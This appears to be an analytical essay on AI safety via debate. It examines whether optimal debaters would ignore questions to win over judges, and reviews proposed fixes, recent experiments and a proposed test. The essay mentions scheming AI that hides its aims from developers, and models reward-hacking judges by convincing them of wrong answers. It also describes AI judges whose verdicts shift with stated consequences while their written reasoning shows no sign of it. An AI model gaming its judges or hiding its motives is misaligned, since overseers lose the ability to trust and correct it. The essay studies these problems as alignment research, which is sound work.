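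Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the post, liked both aims, but usually thought about scaling debate "till human obsolescence rather than superintelligence". He added that methods of this broad kind might plausibly reach superintelligence if people eventually handed the judge's role to powerful AI systems. On this view, debate only has to work until AI systems can replace the people using it, whether or not it would survive perfect play between unlimited debaters. Collman expected the real disagreement to be over whether debate could help to automate alignment research safely, and it wasn't clear to him that it couldn't.

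His doubts there went beyond debaters ignoring the question. He didn't think debate dealt with scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers. He also doubted that AI systems too weak to cause a catastrophe would speed up the most important alignment research more than tenfold. Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, replied that even a scheming AI has to be as convincing as it can on most inputs, because training would remove any other behaviour. Roger assumed that training easily finds the more convincing behaviour. If so, his reply also supports Collman's older argument, because training will find non-answers once they convince the judge better than answers do.

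Shah and Collman then argued about risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when one feels safer. Shah thought Collman's worry would count against most safety work in any field, including seat belts. Collman answered that AI is different because people can build it without understanding it, so research that fixes visible problems may reduce perceived risk far more than actual risk. Shah doubted the effect was large enough to change which research people should do.

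Collman and Shah disagreed about the prospects for technical work in general. Collman thought disaster highly likely without impressive international coordination. Shah agreed that a lot of technical work, including debate, looks harmful to someone who believes this, because it weakens the will to coordinate, but he didn't share the belief. Collman said that if there were 25 years to get things right, he would be keen on most hands-on technical approaches, including debate.

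Shah's more modest target makes the question-ignoring argument less threatening, though perhaps not by much. Collman expects the trouble to start soon after a system becomes better than its users at choosing the next question. Choosing questions is a large part of research, so a system that could automate alignment research would probably have reached that point. But the questions people ask in alignment research are already important, and a good answer to one of them might be worth nearly as much as anything else the debaters could offer. The objection that useful work will come first is therefore fairly strong if people reserve debate for their most urgent problems, but much weaker if they also use it for trivial questions about things like lunch or arithmetic.

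### Do AI judges respond to consequences?

The judges in Collman's examples are human, but in the 2018 design AI models would judge most debates. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling an AI judge about the consequences of its verdicts would change them. They assembled 1,520 fixed responses that were clearly safe, subtly harmful, openly harmful or refusals to answer. Three language models labelled each response safe or unsafe under four sets of background instructions, giving 18,240 judgments. One set was neutral. The others added that low scores would get the evaluated model retrained, that low scores would get it permanently withdrawn, or that high scores would get it released to millions of users.

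A version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 showed the largest shift on the two safety benchmarks. It labelled 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses in one benchmark unsafe under neutral instructions, but 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide release. The warning about retraining, which comes closest to the motive of Collman's judge, lowered the figure to 26.0%.

The overall pattern is less striking. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but they include ties, such as refusals that a judge never labelled unsafe under any instructions. In their full results, the rate of unsafe verdicts fell 46 times and rose 16 times. On the second benchmark, falls outnumbered rises by only 16 to 13.

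The judges also didn't behave like consequentialists. Safety matters more when a model is about to reach millions of users, so Gupta and colleagues predicted that the judges would be stricter in that case. On the first benchmark, the judges mostly became more lenient. The researchers suggest that any mention of high stakes may make these models avoid conflict, whatever the stakes are.

The experiment is only indirect evidence for Collman's claim, because it involved no human judges or debates and nobody gave the AI judges an argument for breaking the rules. It bears more directly on whether developers would notice an AI judge departing from its instructions. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and a keyword search of its reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences it had read about. A developer who checked an AI judge's reasoning for signs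 of ignoring the debate rules might therefore find nothing, even if the consequences had changed its verdict.

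## Can the rules, the judge or the answers be changed to prevent it?

In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, Collman considers several possible fixes and doesn't expect most of them to work. Nearly all of them try to change how the judge decides. The one he thinks would work in practice limits which answers the debaters may give, but it would make debate much less useful.

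### Throwing away the output

A judge might reward Bob because people will then act on his plan. The "counterfactual oracle trick" would remove this reason. Whenever a human judged a debate, developers would use the verdict for training but discard the debaters' answers. People would see answers only from debates judged by a model that predicts human verdicts.

Collman thinks Bob would still win, and he is right. The question-ignoring argument relies only on the premise that a verdict changes what debaters say later, which still holds because the discarded debates train the debaters. Nobody has to act on the plan from this particular debate. Developers could remove the motive by discarding the verdict as well, but then the debate wouldn't train anything.

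### Finding a judge who keeps to the rules

Developers could instead look for a judge who isn't a consequentialist. Collman calls this hypothetical judge "Kant 2.0", after the philosopher who held that we have some duties regardless of the consequences.

Collman sees two problems. A debater might turn Kant 2.0 into a consequentialist, for instance by explaining updateless decision theory, under which people should follow whichever policy would have been best to choose in advance. And a rigid judge might reward accurate instructions for making a dangerous virus because somebody asked for them. He suggests that a second judge, who does care about consequences, could screen out such answers. But this would work only if debaters weren't penalized for rejected answers. Otherwise they would also try to please the second judge, which would bring back the original problem.

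Debate doesn't require a judge who always keeps to the rules, which Collman doubts any human would do. In the payoff table, debaters answer directly whenever *r*, the chance that a question-ignoring answer beats a direct one, is below one half, so a judge who picks the question-ignoring answer 40% of the time would be good enough. But *r* depends on how the judge responds to the best argument the debaters can find, so it may rise as they improve. Collman therefore seems right that a better judge can only postpone the problem, although a delay may be enough for someone who, like Shah, needs debate only for a limited period.

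Collman says the same about teams of judges. A majority vote can make things worse, because it amplifies whatever the individual judges prefer. If each of seven judges independently favours the non-answer with probability 0.6, the majority favours it 71% of the time. Requiring a non-answer to get all seven votes would do better, because each judge would have to favour it about 91% of the time for it to win more than half the time. But judges who hear the same argument won't make independent decisions, and somebody would have to decide which answers ignore the question.

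### Random verdicts and an advocate for the rules

Under Collman's random policy, the judge favours direct answers with probability *p*, so *r* is 1 − *p*. This policy weakens the premise that the judge breaks the rules when enough is at stake, but only if *p* is above one half and the judge sticks to it after hearing Bob.

Software could randomise verdicts instead, but this can't lower *r* below one half. If *r* is 0.9, replacing half of all verdicts with coin flips lowers it to 0.7, and replacing all of them lowers it to 0.5. To lower *r* further, the software would have to identify and choose the direct answer, which would make it the judge.

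Another idea is to add a third AI system whose only job is to argue for following the rules. Collman points out that training this advocate would probably require human verdicts too. His main objection is that optimal debaters would already use any persuasive argument for the rules, so the advocate would have nothing to add.

Suppose the judge would always choose Bob's plan without an argument for following the rules, and the best such argument works 30% of the time. Then *r* is 0.7. If Bob ignores the question, Alice wins 30% of the time by answering it and 50% of the time by ignoring it too, so she ignores it. The argument would have to work more than half the time for her to do better by answering.

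The advocate can't help under optimal play, because both debaters ignore the question and a judge who wants to follow the rules has no direct answer to choose. Collman allows that the advocate might still provide a "saving throw", but it can do so only if one debater has answered the question, as imperfect debaters sometimes will. It could be useful then, especially if its argument doesn't count towards the debaters' length limit.

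### Restricting the answers

Collman thinks that using only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions would eliminate the problem in practice, though not in theory. If the question is whether 2 + 2 = 4, Bob can't answer with a plan to save the world, even if that plan is the most valuable thing he knows. But a judge could still vote for a false answer because of its consequences. For example, a judge asked whether a dam is safe might vote "no" in the hope that a false alarm will get it repaired.

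Such cases are probably rare. Answering "yes" leaves a debater almost as much space for anything more valuable, and the rules require a "yes" or "no" anyway. Bob could still defend the wrong answer, describe his plan, and ask the judge to reward him for the plan. But Alice knows about the plan too and can describe it while defending the right answer, so the judge gains nothing by choosing Bob.

The restriction does less to keep the arguments on topic. If both debaters fill their later turns with valuable information unrelated to the question, the judge learns little about it. The right answer may win when the judge already knows it, but in that case the judge doesn't need the debate.

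The drawback of restricting the answers is that somebody has to know the possible ones in advance. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities, but only if somebody knows how to divide up the possibilities. That doesn't help much with a request for a new proof or a hundred-page summary. The restriction can also be dangerous, because sometimes the only safe response is to explain that the question rests on a misunderstanding. An engineer who asks which of two valves to open may need to hear that opening either would cause an explosion. Collman adds that people may choose a less safe but more convenient system, and "the safety of a system no-one uses isn't important". He would still consider the restriction if nothing else were safe.

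Newer experiments suggest a compromise in which a debater can write any answer and the judge decides only whether it is correct. This keeps much of the generality that Collman expected to lose. But part of the problem returns, because Alice could submit a plan to save the world and ask the judge to mark it correct. A judge may be more reluctant to call the plan a correct answer to "What is 2 + 2?" than to call it the better response, but nobody seems to have tested this.

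### Why existing experiments can't show the problem

Most debate experiments fix the possible answers in advance. Carro and colleagues gave each debater one of two prepared statements to defend and told it to keep to a consistent line of argument. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), two copies of a model likewise defended alternative responses. Neither set-up lets a debater offer something more valuable than an answer.

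Even clear evidence that judges make mistakes may have little bearing on Collman's argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, one of whom was guilty. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to include jargon, logical fallacies, unnecessary length or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's opinion. These changes moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. But participants earned an extra 50 cents for identifying the culprit, and the debaters could offer them nothing except an accusation. The experiment shows that rhetoric can mislead people who are trying to answer the question, but it doesn't show that people will knowingly reward something else.

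Experiments that let debaters write their own answers come closer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play both sides of a debate about mathematics problems. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. When Alice was trained without Bob, she increasingly learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were correct. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him. She reached 77.3% when trained on the true answers.

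The result is encouraging for debate, but the set-up gave debaters almost no room to ignore the question. The judge's instructions concerned only the final answer, and a program penalised any solution that didn't present one in the required format. One finding supports Collman's premise that debaters do whatever wins. In early runs without a length limit, Bob learned to write long critiques, which the judge favoured, and soon won almost every debate. Training can evidently find things that a judge rewards besides correctness. No one has yet tested whether valuable off-topic information is one of them.

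### Judging one small step at a time

Bob has a harder time making his case when the judge sees only a small part of the debate. Barnes and colleagues designed a protocol that narrows the disagreement in stages:

1. Each debater supports its position with two to four short claims.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. The debaters accept or challenge the objections to their own arguments.
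4. They begin a new round about one challenged objection, and continue until they reach a set depth or have no challenged objections left.
5. The judge decides the last dispute, and its winner wins the whole debate.

In their version of the prime-counting game, the judge only has to decide at the end whether there are one or two primes between 5 and 10.

Collman expects this format to help because the judge will probably see Bob's conclusion that the rules should be broken without seeing his reasons. He thinks most judges who are instructed to choose the more accurate claim will do so, even if a line in the transcript tells them to do otherwise. The last dispute may also be so far removed from the opening answers that the judge can't tell which verdict would reward the valuable information.

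But the protocol lets the judge read earlier rounds for context, because isolated claims are often ambiguous. Hiding those rounds would protect the judge from Bob's case but make the dispute harder to understand. Under the protocol, the judge is also supposed to believe anything both debaters accept. If Bob claims that rewarding his plan would do more good than rewarding "4", and Alice can't find a good objection, the judge should believe Bob without hearing his argument, and only has to decide whether to act on that belief.

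Collman is also wary of assuming that a superintelligence couldn't persuade a carefully chosen judge in 1,000 characters. He expects debaters to ignore questions in almost every format with human judges, but thinks they will have to be much more capable before this happens in some formats than in others.

### What newer theory assumes about judges

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives human judgment an even smaller role. Its protocol deals with arguments that contain an error neither debater can find. For example, a debater might claim that a huge number has no factors in any of a thousand ranges. Both debaters may know that the number isn't prime without being able to say which range contains a factor.

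In prover-estimator debate, Alice gives a yes-or-no answer and breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob estimates the probability that each claim is true, instead of having to find the error. Alice then picks one claim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. In most rounds, a formula sets the rewards by checking whether Bob's estimates are consistent with each other, and human judgment is used only in the last round. The main theorems imply that Alice will almost always answer correctly at equilibrium if she can support her answers with arguments that aren't too sensitive to the exact probabilities of the smaller claims.

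Like earlier theory, the proof treats human judgment as an oracle. An oracle has no preferences about what debaters learn, so this model leaves out the motive in Collman's argument. If real people voted according to consequences, the theorem wouldn't make their votes judgments about truth. The paper doesn't address Collman's point, but the protocol might still help in practice, because Alice's answer is a single bit and the human judge sees only a small claim at the end.

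The institute's safety case is more explicit about what it requires of people. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. It assumes "good human input", meaning that human verdicts, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough. This requires limits on people's systematic errors about the world and on the simulation's systematic errors about people. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

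The safety case discusses biases, emotions and faulty reasoning, but not a judge who knows the correct answer and rewards a different one because of its effects. Such a judge would violate its condition, so the safety case assumes that Collman's problem won't arise. One test it proposes compares human verdicts with known answers in subjects such as mathematics. This test would miss the problem unless the debaters could also offer the judge something more valuable than the answer.

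The setting Buhl and colleagues plan for reduces the risk. They exclude questions that involve value judgments, and many of their debates concern yes-or-no questions such as whether an answer is true. They also suggest a debate about whether a finished research paper is "informative relative to the original question". That debate should catch a paper that ignores its question, as long as the judge follows the rules.

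### Would an AI judge inherit the problem?

Collman concludes that getting reliable answers from highly capable debaters seems to require a non-human judge in every debate. The judge would have to use debate to serve human values without applying those values afresh to each verdict, and he doesn't know how to build such a judge.

Using a model that accurately predicts human verdicts as the judge wouldn't prevent the problem. If people would choose Bob's plan over the answer "4", the model will choose it too. It doesn't need to care about the consequences itself to imitate people who do. The safety case requires a faithful simulation, which would preserve this behaviour. If the model's training examples contain no off-topic answers, it will have to extrapolate to judge one, and developers won't know the verdict in advance.

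They could instead train a model on questions with known answers to predict whether an answer is correct, and then stop updating it. This challenges the premise that the judge is deciding what would be best for the world. It looks more promising than imitating human verdicts, but the model would still have to generalise to questions whose answers nobody knows. The model might also respond to talk of consequences, as the AI judges in *Context Over Content* did, and a debater could mention consequences.

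### How to test it

Collman asked for ways to test the argument empirically without assuming the conclusion. One could start with human judges and simple questions, such as which of two cities is further north. The instructions tell the judge to choose the response that best answers the question. Alice answers it in her own words. Bob instead offers something true that a separate group has already rated for usefulness, such as news of a safety recall for a common heater. Alice then argues for following the instructions, and Bob argues for an exception.

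The researchers tell a random half of the judges that their verdicts will train the debaters and affect what other people hear. They tell the other half that training is over and their verdicts will change nothing. Both statements should be true, so the researchers have to train debaters on the first group's verdicts. Each judge says which response better answers the question and, separately, which one wins. A judge who says Alice answered the question better but gives Bob the win has understood the question and chosen to reward something else.

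Bob's share of the wins in each group estimates *r* for these debaters. If his share is higher among judges who know that their verdicts matter, they are probably rewarding him partly because of the training signal. If it is equally high in both groups, judges are rewarding him for some other reason. With about 390 judges in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares of 40% and 50%. Varying how useful Bob's information is would show how useful it has to be before judges break the rules.

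Collman's claim is about the best possible debaters, so a low *r* at first wouldn't refute it. The researchers could have a model write many versions of both sides' arguments, keep the most successful ones and try them on new judges. Repeating this would show whether *r* rises or falls as both sides become more persuasive. With AI judges, they could also train debaters over thousands of free-form debates and count how often the debaters stop answering the question.
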